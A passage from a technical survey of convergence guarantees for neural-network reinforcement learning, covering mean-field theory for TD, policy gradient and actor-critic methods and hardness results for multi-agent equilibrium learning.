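The other units affect this velocity only through the predictions. In a wide network the predictions are averages over many units and hardly fluctuate, so units that start independently remain almost independent. As the width grows and the steps shrink, the distribution follows the continuity equation

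∂ν_t/∂t = −div( ν_t g(·;ν_t) ),

up to a constant that sets the speed. The equation expresses that units move with velocity g but never appear or disappear.

### Convexity in the distribution

The prediction is nonlinear in the parameters but linear in their distribution ν. Suppose each unit outputs the product of its two parameters, and the target is 1. Units at (1,1) and (−1,−1) both output 1, but a unit at their average, (0,0), outputs 0, so the squared error is not convex in the parameters. A network with half its units at (1,1) and half at (−1,−1) still predicts 1. In general, the squared error for a fixed target is convex in ν, so ordinary supervised learning has no bad local minima among distributions.

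Convexity alone does not guarantee that training succeeds, because gradient descent moves units rather than mixing distributions. If every unit in the example starts at (0,0), every gradient is zero and the prediction stays at 0. Proofs therefore either assume that the initial units are spread widely enough or add noise that keeps spreading them. *Convergence of Mean-field Langevin dynamics* describes noisy gradient descent for supervised learning as minimising a convex loss plus an entropy term.

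TD does not fit this framework, because its semigradient flow does not descend any function of ν. Zhang and colleagues instead adapt the one-point monotonicity of the linearised proof. They measure the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance W₂, the smallest root mean square distance that units must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let Q* be the solution of the projected Bellman equation over infinitely wide networks with α = 1, and write Q* = ∫φ dν̄. The initial network outputs zero, so the mixture

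ν* = (1 − 1/α) ν₀ + (1/α) ν̄

represents Q* exactly once the network multiplies its output by α. Its distance from ν₀ is of order 1/α.

Now let e = Q(·;ν_t) − Q*, and let v(θ) be the displacement that carries a unit of ν_t towards ν*. To first order, this displacement changes the predictions by −e. The error in that approximation comes from the curvature of φ and is of order αW₂², which is of order 1/α. The expression E[e(x)²] − γE[e(x)e(x′)] then appears as before, and on-policy sampling gives

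d/dt ( ½ W₂(ν_t,ν*)² ) ≤ −η(1−γ) E[e²] + ηC/α,

where η sets the speed and C does not depend on α.

### The theorem for TD and Q-learning

With η = 1/α², integrating this inequality shows that at the best time up to T,

E[ (Q(x;ν_t) − Q*(x))² ] ≤ D²/(2(1−γ)T) + C/((1−γ)α).

D² is the chi-squared divergence of ν̄ from ν₀, which measures how much the ideal distribution differs from the initial one. The theorem requires D² to be finite, the units to be bounded and smooth, and the data to be on-policy. It does not require added noise. The target Q* does not depend on the random seed, unlike the solution in Cai and colleagues' theorem.

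The features evolve towards the globally optimal ones, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but only in a limited sense, because the distance the features travel and the remaining error are both of order 1/α. At γ = 0.9, reducing the error term to 0.01 requires α = 1,000C, and the target distribution is then within order 1/(1,000C) of the initial one. A large output scale with an initial output of zero also generally produces lazy training. The theorem adds that, for a fixed error, the movement does not have to vanish as the network widens.

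The guarantee for finite networks is much weaker. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the step-size error, it adds an error of about B·exp(BT)/√m, because small differences between the network and its limit can grow exponentially during training. If B = 1, keeping this term below 0.1 takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ units for T = 10 and 2 × 10¹⁹ for T = 20, although doubling T only halves the optimisation term. The linearised proofs also require large widths, but these grow as powers of the desired accuracy.

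For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues prove the same rate with (γ+κ)/κ in place of 1/(1−γ). They assume the exploration condition that Cai and colleagues used, and κ is the margin in that condition. The condition must now hold for every pair of infinitely wide networks. If these networks can approximate any function, then by the earlier argument the condition fails at γ = 0.9, even with two actions.

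### Policy gradient without noise

A policy gradient is a true gradient of the expected reward, so the mean-field flow performs gradient ascent on that function. But the expected reward is neither convex nor concave in the policy, and turning network outputs into probabilities adds another nonlinearity. In *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, Agazzi and Lu (2020) replaced convexity with a condition on what the network can represent.

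Their policy is π(a|s) ∝ exp(f(s,a)), where f is an infinitely wide network whose units have the form φ = ω₀h(s,a;ω), with output weight ω₀. The reward includes τ times the policy's entropy. With a single state, the velocity of a unit's output weight is

∫ h(a;ω) ( r(a) − τf(a) − V ) π(a) da,

where V is the current regularised value. Suppose training has stopped at a distribution that includes units with every possible ω. The integral is then zero for every ω. If combinations of the functions h can approximate any function, only zero is orthogonal to all of them, so f = r/τ plus a constant. The policy is therefore proportional to exp(r/τ), the optimal policy for the regularised reward. With several states, the same argument makes the policy satisfy the optimal Bellman equation.

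The initial distribution does not have to include every output weight. For example, all the output weights can start at zero if the hidden weights are spread over the whole parameter space. A continuous flow cannot open a gap in this spread in finite time. Agazzi and Lu show that the units cannot collapse onto a bad stationary point in the limit either, because some output weights would keep growing near such a point.

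They prove that if the flow converges, its limit is optimal, but they do not prove that it converges, so they give no rate. They also prove that a finite network approaches the flow at any fixed time as its width tends to infinity, but they do not bound the width needed.

In their experiments, 800-unit networks learned from exact gradients in a one-state problem and in a problem with 100 states and 100 actions. The gap from the optimum fell steadily in every run, though at different speeds. The researchers had generated the optimal policy from a five-unit network, so the 800-unit networks could represent it. The experiments therefore tested the optimisation but not the condition on what the network can represent.

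### Convergence through strong noise

Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation*, supply the missing convergence by regularising the network's parameters as well as its policy. They maximise

J(ν) = V(π_ν) − (σ²/2) KL(ν‖ν_prior),

where ν_prior is a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian. In a finite network, each unit follows the policy gradient, feels a pull towards the prior and receives Gaussian noise of strength σ. They first prove that J never decreases along the flow, even at σ = 0. Since the reward is bounded, it must settle at some level, but without noise the distribution might keep drifting, and the level might not be optimal.

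Their convergence theorem requires

β = σ²κ/2 − C₂ − L > 0,

where κ measures how sharply the prior pulls units back (this κ is unrelated to the one for Q-learning). C₂ bounds how fast the policy gradient changes as a unit moves, and L how fast it changes as the whole distribution moves. If β is positive, the pull outweighs both effects, and any two copies of the flow approach each other. Then J has a unique maximiser ν*, and W₂(ν_t,ν*) shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt). This is last-iterate convergence, to the optimum of J and not of the original reward.

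The required noise can dominate the objective. Kerimkulov and colleagues compute the constants for a one-state problem in which each unit multiplies a bounded function of its parameters by a fixed random feature of the action. With a single feature, an entropy weight of 0.1 and all bounds equal to 1, C₂ + L is 9. For a prior with κ = 1, the penalty is more than 9 times the KL divergence. At the maximiser of J, the penalty cannot exceed the reward gained by moving away from the prior. If the prior gives a uniform policy, this limits the ratio of any two action probabilities to e^(4/9), or about 1.56, although the same network could represent a ratio of e², or about 7.4.

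Weaker noise suffices in special cases. Kerimkulov and colleagues give an example with a quadratic reward, where convergence is exponential for any σ above zero. If the reward for action a is 2a − a² and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the best average action is 1 and the learned average is 4/(4+σ²), which is 0.99 at σ = 0.2 but only 0.5 at σ = 2. Kerimkulov and colleagues expect less structured problems to need a larger σ, and they regard the strongly regularised case as between the mean-field and lazy regimes.

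Noise can also keep the errors from finite width and step size at order 1/m + η throughout training, where η is now the step size, instead of letting them grow exponentially. However, the theorem assumes exact policy gradients, so it does not cover the critic.

### Learning both networks

*Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) combines an actor with a mean-field critic trained by TD. It proves that the actor converges to the globally optimal policy at a sublinear rate when the critic learns sufficiently faster than the actor. The critic's features can change, but only within a neighbourhood of their initial values, as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem for TD.

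*Mean Field Langevin Actor-Critic* (Yamamoto, Oko and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to both networks. Its critic has an outer and an inner loop. Each outer step uses the current TD error to set up a regression problem with a penalty on large changes. With the target fixed, this problem is convex in the distribution, and the inner loop solves it approximately by noisy gradient descent. The method gains this convexity, which ordinary TD lacks, by changing the algorithm, whereas Settai and colleagues' proof for noisy mean-field TD keeps the semigradient update.

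Yamamoto and colleagues prove that the actor converges linearly to the global optimum of a KL-regularised problem, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their analysis covers discrete steps and finitely many units, and separates the errors due to regularisation, discretisation and the critic. It assumes that the networks can represent the relevant functions and that the data cover the states the optimal policy visits. In the experiments, the critic was more accurate than TD(1), a standard TD method, after the same number of episodes. They describe the work as the first proof of global optimality beyond lazy training for an actor-critic method with two neural networks. The 2021 result weakens that claim, although the critic in that result has to stay near its starting point.

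### What a single TD step learns

In November 2026, Li and colleagues asked what the hidden layer of a finite network learns from TD. Their network has the 1/√m factor of the lazy regime, and ordinary gradient steps train all its weights without added noise. They built a family of problems in which the answer is known. An episode has H stages, and at each stage the agent observes a point x on a sphere in d dimensions. Rewards and transitions depend on x only through a few unknown quadratic functions. Whatever the estimate of later values, the expected TD target for action a then has the form

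c_a + xᵀC_a x.

The agent must learn the matrices C_a from raw observations. Each stage has its own two-layer ReLU network, whose initial predictions are all zero. The agent explores with uniformly random actions. After each batch of episodes, it takes one gradient step with frozen targets and then copies the new network into the target network.

Li and colleagues restore the original output weights after the first informative step to isolate the change in the hidden layer. The resulting network's output covaries positively with the quadratic signal, so the hidden weights have moved in a useful direction. They also prove that suitable output weights on the new features can approximate the whole target. For d = 10, two actions and two equally sampled stages, these output weights are about 276 times their initial size. The error bound multiplies the sampling and width errors by a factor of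 order 14,000, so the guarantee needs a great deal of data.

They then compare the full step with one that trains only the output layer on the same data. For the quadratic signal, the hidden weights contribute 2d + 1 times as much to the new prediction as the output weights do, so the full step's response is 2(d + 1) times as large as the output-only step's, or 22 times for d = 10. Both responses are small. In the same example, the full step recovers 0.38% of the signal and the output-only step recovers 0.017%. With enough data and width, the full step has a strictly smaller prediction error than the output-only step.

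The factor of 2(d+1) comes from the neural tangent kernel at initialisation. A lazy network also trains its hidden weights, so an infinitely wide linearised network would have the same advantage over one with a frozen hidden layer. This advantage therefore does not show that the network outperforms its kernel, but the theorem does show that movements too small to affect the linear approximation can still store information about the problem.

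A further theorem covers many steps in a narrower family with two actions and a reward only at the last stage. Under random exploration, the true values at earlier stages are the same for both actions, so they give no guidance. The maximum in the target provides some guidance, because if the next stage's estimates are c + βg(x′) and c − βg(x′), their maximum is c + β|g(x′)|. This is correlated with g(x′), so it indicates which action at the earlier stage leads to better states. A rough estimate at one stage can therefore train the stage before it, while both continue to improve.

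After K steps, the error at every stage is at most

exp(−λK/(16H))

plus sampling and width errors, apart from a constant at each stage that does not affect the choice of action. Here λ is of order 1/d. The values at earlier stages are very small, however. With d = 10, H = 2 and the smallest number of quadratic features, the action-dependent part of the optimal value is at most 0.0625 at the last stage and 0.00013 at the first. The exponential term falls below the second figure only after about 9,400 steps.

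Li and colleagues also bound the regret over T episodes by order d³H^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The bound requires T/H to exceed (d+1)^(7/2)λ⁻⁷ times constants and the eighth power of a logarithm. For d = 10, (d+1)^(7/2)λ⁻⁷ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁴.

### The two regimes compared

| Result | Is convergence proved? | Rate | Noise or regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, TD | Yes, to within order 1/α of the projected solution, at the best time in the run | 1/T | None |
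| Zhang and colleagues, Q-learning | The same, under the exploration condition | 1/T | None |
| Agazzi and Lu, policy gradient | No, but any limit is optimal | None | Entropy of the policy |
| Kerimkulov and colleagues, policy gradient | Yes, to the regularised optimum | Exponential | Strong noise and a pull towards a prior |
| *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics*, actor-critic | Yes, with separated learning speeds | Sublinear | No noise |
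| Yamamoto and colleagues, actor-critic | Yes, to the regularised optimum | Exponential | Noise and a KL penalty |
| Li and colleagues, TD with a maximum | Yes, in a constructed family, up to sampling and width errors | Exponential | None |

The linearised proofs establish convergence for finite networks without noise, from sampled data and in some cases with many layers. However, they compare the result only with the best function that random initial features can represent within a limited distance. The mean-field theorems compare it with the best function under any choice of features, though only for networks with one hidden layer.

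None of the mean-field theorems in the table proves that plain, unregularised training converges to an exact optimum while the features move far from their starting point.

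## Counterexamples and hardness theorems for several learners

When several agents learn at once, some steps of the single-agent proofs survive with worse constants, while others fail at any width.

### The single-agent proof, step by step

The most direct effect is on the Bellman target. Hold one agent's policy fixed and let another agent change its policy by δ, meaning that its action probabilities in each state shift by at most δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first agent's expected reward for any action changes by at most δ. Its next-state distribution also shifts by at most δ. Values range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), so this shift changes the expected next value by at most δ/(1−γ). The largest change D in the first agent's Q-function therefore satisfies

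D ≤ δ + γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and so D ≤ δ/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.9 this bound is 100δ, and some games nearly reach it. In one such game, two agents each receive 1 at every step as long as both stay in a room, and nothing from the moment either leaves. If both always stay, each agent's expected discounted return is 10. If one of them leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, the return falls to 0.99/0.109, or about 9.08. The loss is about 0.92, close to the bound of 1 for δ = 0.01.

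A critic can follow a slowly moving target. If the entries of a tabular critic move towards their targets at rate κ, its error eventually falls to at most v/(κ(1−γ)), where v is the speed at which the true Q-values move. When the other agent's policy changes at rate u, v is at most u/(1−γ)², so at γ = 0.9 the error can be as large as 1,000u/κ. A single actor-critic agent has a similar problem, since a change of δ in its own policy shifts its Q-function by up to γδ/(1−γ)². But the single-agent proof shows that these changes bring the policy closer to the optimum, whereas other agents' changes need not do so. In *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022) point out that many convergence proofs reduce the problem by giving the agents different update rules, which is hard to justify when the agents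 have equal roles.

The improvement step is harder to repair. Mirror descent reduces the divergence from the optimal policy because the optimal policy never does worse than the current one. With several agents, the natural substitute is the sum of each agent's divergence from its equilibrium policy. For small steps, this sum falls only if the agents' total gain is positive, where each agent's gain is what it would get by switching alone to its equilibrium policy. In the Hawk-Dove game of the first section, let p and q be the probabilities of a₁ and b₁. The total gain from switching to the fair coin is 4(p − ½)(q − ½). At p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 this is −0.04, so mirror descent moves the players away from the fair-coin equilibrium and towards (a₁,b₂).

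Hawk-Dove also shows why having several equilibria is a problem for value learning. If the row player aims for (a₁,b₂) and the column player for (a₂,b₁), they play (a₁,b₁), which is not an equilibrium. Suppose instead that a central algorithm selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and uses its value as the Bellman target. The two pure equilibria tie with a total of 6. Raising the row player's payoff of 5 by 0.01 makes the row player's value 5.01, while raising the column player's payoff of 5 by 0.01 makes the row player's value 1. A small error in the estimates can therefore change the target by 4. In the single-agent case, the maximum over actions never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values, which is why the Bellman operator is a contraction.

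If each of N agents has k actions, there are k^N joint actions. The input to a network that evaluates joint actions grows only linearly with N, but the data must still distinguish the joint actions. With a flexible function class, Cai and colleagues' exploration condition for Q-learning requires γ to be below one over the square root of the number of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so a central learner with such a class would need γ below 1/32 to meet the condition.

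### Rotation in a bilinear game

In matching pennies, let x be the probability of heads minus the probability of tails for the player who wants the coins to differ, and let y be the same quantity for the other player. The first player loses f(x,y) = xy on average, and the second gains that amount. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both toss fair coins. Since x and y lie between −1 and 1, the Nash gap is |x| + |y|.

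Suppose that each player computes its number with an infinitely wide linearised network at one fixed input, where the neural tangent kernel has the value k. The gradient of xy with respect to the first network's weights is y times the gradient of x, and the squared length of the gradient of x is k. With very small steps, gradient descent for the first player and ascent for the second give

dx/dt = −ky, dy/dt = kx.

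The derivative of x² + y² is zero, so the players circle the equilibrium forever and complete a turn every 2π/k units of time. On a circle of radius 0.2, the Nash gap keeps varying between 0.2 and 0.28.

Simultaneous steps of size η are worse. They replace (x, y) with (x − ηky, y + ηkx), which multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η²k². The squared distance doubles in about 70 steps at ηk = 0.1, or slightly more than one turn, and in about 6,900 steps at ηk = 0.01, or 11 turns. Step sizes that shrink fast enough can limit the total growth, but no step size reduces the distance.

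This does not happen in the TD proof, because the inner product of the expected semigradient with the error is at least (1−γ)E[e²], which outweighs the terms of order η² when the step is small. Here the corresponding inner product is (y, −x)·(x, y) = 0, so only the harmful η² term remains. Width does not affect this calculation, because both networks can represent the equilibrium exactly and their kernels stay constant, which leaves no approximation error for extra units to remove. In a finite network, the growth also eventually makes the linear approximation inaccurate. A thousand steps at ηk = 0.1 would multiply the distance by about 145, so the weights would leave any fixed region around their starting point unless they were constrained.

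Over a full turn of the continuous motion, x and y each average zero. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proved that with simultaneous steps and no bounds on x and y, even the averages diverge. With alternating steps, x and y stay bounded. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) restates the known result that simultaneous steps diverge at every step size in unconstrained bilinear games of any dimension.

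Where averaging works, it applies to policies but not, in general, to network weights. If a softmax policy assigns its first action log-odds of 0 at one time and 4 at another, the average probability is 0.74, but the average log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.88. Pattathil and colleagues show that softmax outputs also make the game nonconvex for one player and nonconcave for the other, even for tabular policies. They also prove that the parameters of ordinary natural policy gradient may fail to converge at any step size while the policy converges. Their example needs only one active player, so other learners are not the cause. In a two-action problem with a limit of 80 on each parameter, both parameters reach the limit and the resulting policy is uniform, although the best regularised policy chooses the first action 73% of the time. Linearised proofs require the parameters to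 stay near their starting point, so they need more than convergence of the policy.

Zero-sum games with continuing play can violate the Minty property, a weak inequality that the bilinear game satisfies with equality. The property requires a point z* for which the inner product of the players' gradient field with z − z* is never negative. Anagnostides and colleagues recall a game in which it fails. The first player tries to minimise the total payoff. Its first action ends the game with probability s, and its second action ends it immediately. If the first player chooses its first action, the payoff in that round is −1 against the second player's first action and ε against the second. If it chooses its second action, these payoffs are −ε and 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose their second action. Suppose s = ε = 0.1 and both players choose each action with equal probability. The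 gradient then moves the first player's probability away from its equilibrium value at a rate of 1.47 and the second player's towards it at a rate of 1.09, so the distance from equilibrium grows at first. The distance may shrink later, but a proof that relies on it never growing does not work.

### Learners that do not know one another's rewards

Changing the learning rates or the regulariser changes the path of learning, but no rule in a broad class converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, as Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's motion depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent policy gradient is uncoupled. They prove that for some games, every uncoupled dynamic fails to converge to the Nash equilibrium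 either in the game itself or in another game arbitrarily close to it, even when each of these games has only one equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, memoryless dynamics in continuous time, and requires a convergent dynamic to have a stable linear approximation at the equilibrium.

One of their two proofs uses James Jordan's 1993 game, which has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to one where player 1 chooses its first action with probability y instead, while the other two still play 1/2. A dynamic that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an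 uncoupled dynamic must also leave it at rest at that point in the original game. This holds for every y near 1/2, so the derivative of player 1's velocity with respect to its own probability is zero at the original equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players, so the Jacobian of the dynamic, the matrix of all such derivatives, has a trace of zero. Its eigenvalues add up to the trace, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

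Infinitely wide linearised networks follow an uncoupled dynamic of this kind. If each network outputs the log-odds of its player's first action, again with kernel value k, player 1's probability x₁ obeys

dx₁/dt = k x₁²(1−x₁)²(1−2x₂),

and the other two follow the same rule with the indices shifted. Close to the equilibrium, equal deviations by all three players shrink. Deviations that add up to zero spiral outwards and double about every 11/k units of time. Two players in matching pennies circle at a constant distance when steps are very small, but these three move away from equilibrium from almost every nearby starting point.

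The theorem has several exceptions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled dynamics can converge to Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, and to correlated equilibria in general. They conclude that either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic must involve some coordination. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can almost surely reach a pure Nash equilibrium if one exists. Such procedures search until they find an equilibrium rather than following a gradient.

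*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that ordinary policy gradient can fail in a simple class of Markov games. Each game is a linear quadratic regulator with several players, each of which has its own quadratic cost and controls a matrix that maps the state to its action. With a single agent, policy gradient reaches the optimum. The paper proves that, with several agents, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium if the initial states vary in every direction, but policy gradient may be unable to reach it. If the equilibrium is a saddle point of the players' joint gradient dynamics, simultaneous gradient steps converge to it only from a measure-zero set of nearby starting points.

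Gradient descent can move players away from an equilibrium even when it is the only one. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize x²/2 + 2xy, and the other chooses y to minimize y²/2 + 2xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each player's best response is unique. From (0.1, −0.1), however, gradient descent increases x at a rate of 0.1 and decreases y at the same rate. As each player moves towards its current best response, the other player's best response moves away from zero twice as fast.

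Mazumdar and colleagues then generated random two-player linear-quadratic games, many of which had saddle-type equilibria. In simulations, the players settled into cycles whose time average was not a Nash equilibrium, so averaging would not help here, although it does in matching pennies. The players' policies can represent the equilibrium exactly, so approximation error is again not the cause. The result applies to general-sum games in which the players update simultaneously with exact gradients. For zero-sum linear-quadratic games, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves global convergence when one player leads with natural gradient steps and the other follows.

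### Dynamics that may use every player's payoffs

A dynamic designed with full knowledge of the game can always reach an equilibrium, because its designer can compute one in advance and make every strategy move straight towards it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove an impossibility theorem for such dynamics under a stricter definition of convergence, which requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if the dynamic can bring it back to itself with the help of arbitrarily small jumps.

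In one game with two players and three actions each, no continuous, deterministic, memoryless dynamic meets this requirement. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of strategies has no holes. If every strategy flowed to the loop in the required sense, the loop and the space would have the same topological invariants, which they do not. The straight-line dynamic fails because small jumps can carry the players along the loop to another equilibrium and then slightly off it. The dynamic then moves them across the interior back to its target, and the circuit can repeat. The interior points on this route are therefore chain recurrent, but they are not equilibria.

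The theorem extends to approximate equilibria for a set of games with positive measure, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It again requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the approximate equilibria. A dynamic can still end at one of them. The abstract's claim that any dynamic in these games has starting points that do not end up at a Nash equilibrium is therefore broader than the theorem.

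In February 2026, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, narrowed its claim in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They stress that the original proof needs both the strict definition of convergence and a degenerate game, meaning one with coincidental ties among best responses. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and for those games they describe two families of dynamics that do converge. However, a single step of these dynamics is hard to compute. In the straight-line family, for example, the direction of motion at any point defines a line that contains an equilibrium. The paper gives a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium on a given line, so computing the direction is as hard as computing an equilibrium.

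They conjecture that, in general, if each step of a dynamic takes polynomial time and the dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then Nash equilibria can be found in polynomial time, even if the dynamic itself takes exponentially many steps. They prove versions of this for their two families, and show that adding an efficiently computable measure of progress would also have unlikely consequences for complexity theory. The general conjecture remains open. A gradient step on a network takes polynomial time, so if the conjecture is true, no training rule built from such steps can converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game unless Nash equilibria can be found in polynomial time.

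### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Complexity theorems apply to every algorithm, including training methods not yet invented. The relevant class is PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game is already PPAD-hard, but computing a coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game takes polynomial time.

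Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, show that this advantage can disappear when there are many states. They study stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities whenever the game returns to a state. If the equilibrium condition must hold from every state, computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium to some fixed accuracy is PPAD-hard with two players and γ = 1/2. If the condition must hold only on average over the initial state, they prove hardness for an accuracy proportional to 1/S, where S is the number of states. Hardness at a fixed accuracy then depends on a further conjecture.

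The proof turns a circuit into a game. The probability of an action in a state represents a value in the circuit, and the rewards and transitions give the players an incentive to satisfy each gate. Only one player acts in each state, so a shared signal has nothing to coordinate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is effectively a Nash equilibrium.

The hardness theorem limits what can be proved about wide networks. Training a network with polynomially many units for polynomially many steps takes polynomial time. If such training, from a random start, reached a stationary equilibrium in every two-player game, to the theorem's fixed accuracy and from every state, it would be a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-hard problems. The requirements of the single-agent theorems are polynomial in the target error, apart from constants such as the mismatch coefficient. A general-sum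 version could still hold if its constants grew exponentially, or if it guaranteed convergence only in the limit, without a rate. For convergence without a rate, the theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell excludes many deterministic dynamics.

Coarse correlated equilibria are no longer hard to compute if the policy can depend on the time step. Rewards beyond about log(1/ε)/(1−γ) steps hardly matter, so if the game is known, an algorithm can work backward from that step and solve one matrix game per state and step. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this takes 46 steps and produces 46 tables of joint action probabilities instead of one. A Nash equilibrium remains hard to compute, because it is already hard in a single matrix game, which is a special case.

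Anagnostides and colleagues prove that optimistic policy gradient finds a stationary Nash equilibrium to accuracy ε in about 1/ε² iterations when one player controls all transitions and the game has equilibrium collapse. Optimistic policy gradient adds a correction based on the previous gradient. Equilibrium collapse means that the players' marginal strategies in every coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. The games of Daskalakis and colleagues have equilibrium collapse but two controllers, so collapse alone is not enough.

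*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) shows that a single controller is not enough either, because computing stationary coarse correlated equilibria remains PPAD-hard with two players and two actions each. The proof does not rely on equilibrium collapse. In one state of an example from the paper, the players choose action 0 together with probability 4/5 and action 1 together with probability 1/5, and one of them earns 1 for matching. If they chose independently at the same frequencies, they would match only 68% of the time, and that player could do better by always choosing 0, which matches 80% of the time. The equilibrium therefore depends on coordination. The problem becomes easy if the controller has no influence on rewards, because the other players can then solve each state separately.

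### Independent learning without regret

A standard method avoids these difficulties in matrix games. If each player uses an algorithm whose average regret, the gap between its payoff and that of the best fixed action in hindsight, tends to zero, the average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) ask whether this method also works when the actions are whole policies in a Markov game.

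They prove three negative results for games with a finite number of steps:

- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret for both, unless PPAD-hard problems have polynomial-time solutions.
- With three players, the same holds for policies that may depend on the history, under a slightly stronger assumption that also excludes randomised algorithms.
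- With m players in an unknown game, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that is exponential in m, whatever its computing power.

All three results also apply when one central program chooses the policies, as long as the players randomise independently within each episode.

If the players go through T policies in training, their average play is a mixture of T independent policies. The proof uses the fact that a player who deviates can infer from the opponents' moves during an episode which of the T policies is in use, and respond to it. For example, in repeated matching pennies, an opponent who picks a side at random and keeps it for the whole episode is unpredictable only in the first round. If T is small and even this kind of deviation brings no gain, one of the policies must contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of a matrix game built into the Markov game. An efficient no-regret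 algorithm would therefore compute Nash equilibria efficiently.

The results depend on this strong notion of regret. Foster and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm achieves vanishing regret against alternatives that ignore the history. Farina and colleagues observe that learning without regret is also efficient when a single player controls the transitions between states, because the other players cannot affect how often the game visits each state. This learning produces an equilibrium in which a shared random seed selects one stationary policy for each player at the start. In the same games, finding a single stationary rule that coordinates the players in each state remains PPAD-hard.

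V-learning, which several groups developed around 2021, does not guarantee low regret during training. The agents learn independently and use shared random numbers only afterwards, to extract a coarse correlated equilibrium from their past play. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the number of samples it needs grows with the size of the largest individual action set rather than the number of joint actions, but the resulting policy depends on the history. Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm, SPoCMAR, finds an equilibrium whose policy depends only on the state and the time step. For H steps, S states and at most A actions per agent, it needs about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With H = S = 10, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, so a polynomial bound can still be far from practical. Both algorithms use tables, so neither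 result covers neural networks.

| Goal in a general-sum Markov game | Worst case | Special cases that are tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary Nash equilibrium | PPAD-hard | Two-player zero-sum games; one controller with equilibrium collapse |
| Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | PPAD-hard, even with one controller | The same, and games whose controller does not affect rewards |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on the time step | Polynomial | |
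| Coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on the history | Polynomial | |
| Independent policies with vanishing regret | No polynomial-time algorithm, under the assumptions above | One controller; regret against policies that ignore the history |

Learning can be easy in typical games even when it is hard in the worst case. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers randomly chosen matrix games that have a pure Nash equilibrium. If the number of players is large enough relative to the number of actions, a simple learning rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games, although no such rule works in all of them.

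## Proofs for cooperating agents with a shared reward

When all agents receive the same reward, they jointly maximise one function, the expected discounted reward J. This removes the conflicts of interest behind most of the negative results in the previous section. However, separate learners can still converge to a poor Nash equilibrium, as in the two-state problem with one agent in charge of each state, so the single-agent guarantee does not hold.

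### A worse equilibrium that attracts

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.6 |

If the first player chooses A with probability x and the second with probability y, the expected shared reward is J = xy + 0.6(1−x)(1−y). The slope of J in x is 1.6y − 0.6, so the first player moves towards A only if the second chooses A more than 37.5% of the time. The pair (B,B) is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 0.6. If both players follow the gradient in very small steps, they end at (B,B) whenever x + y starts below 0.75, which covers 28% of starting points.

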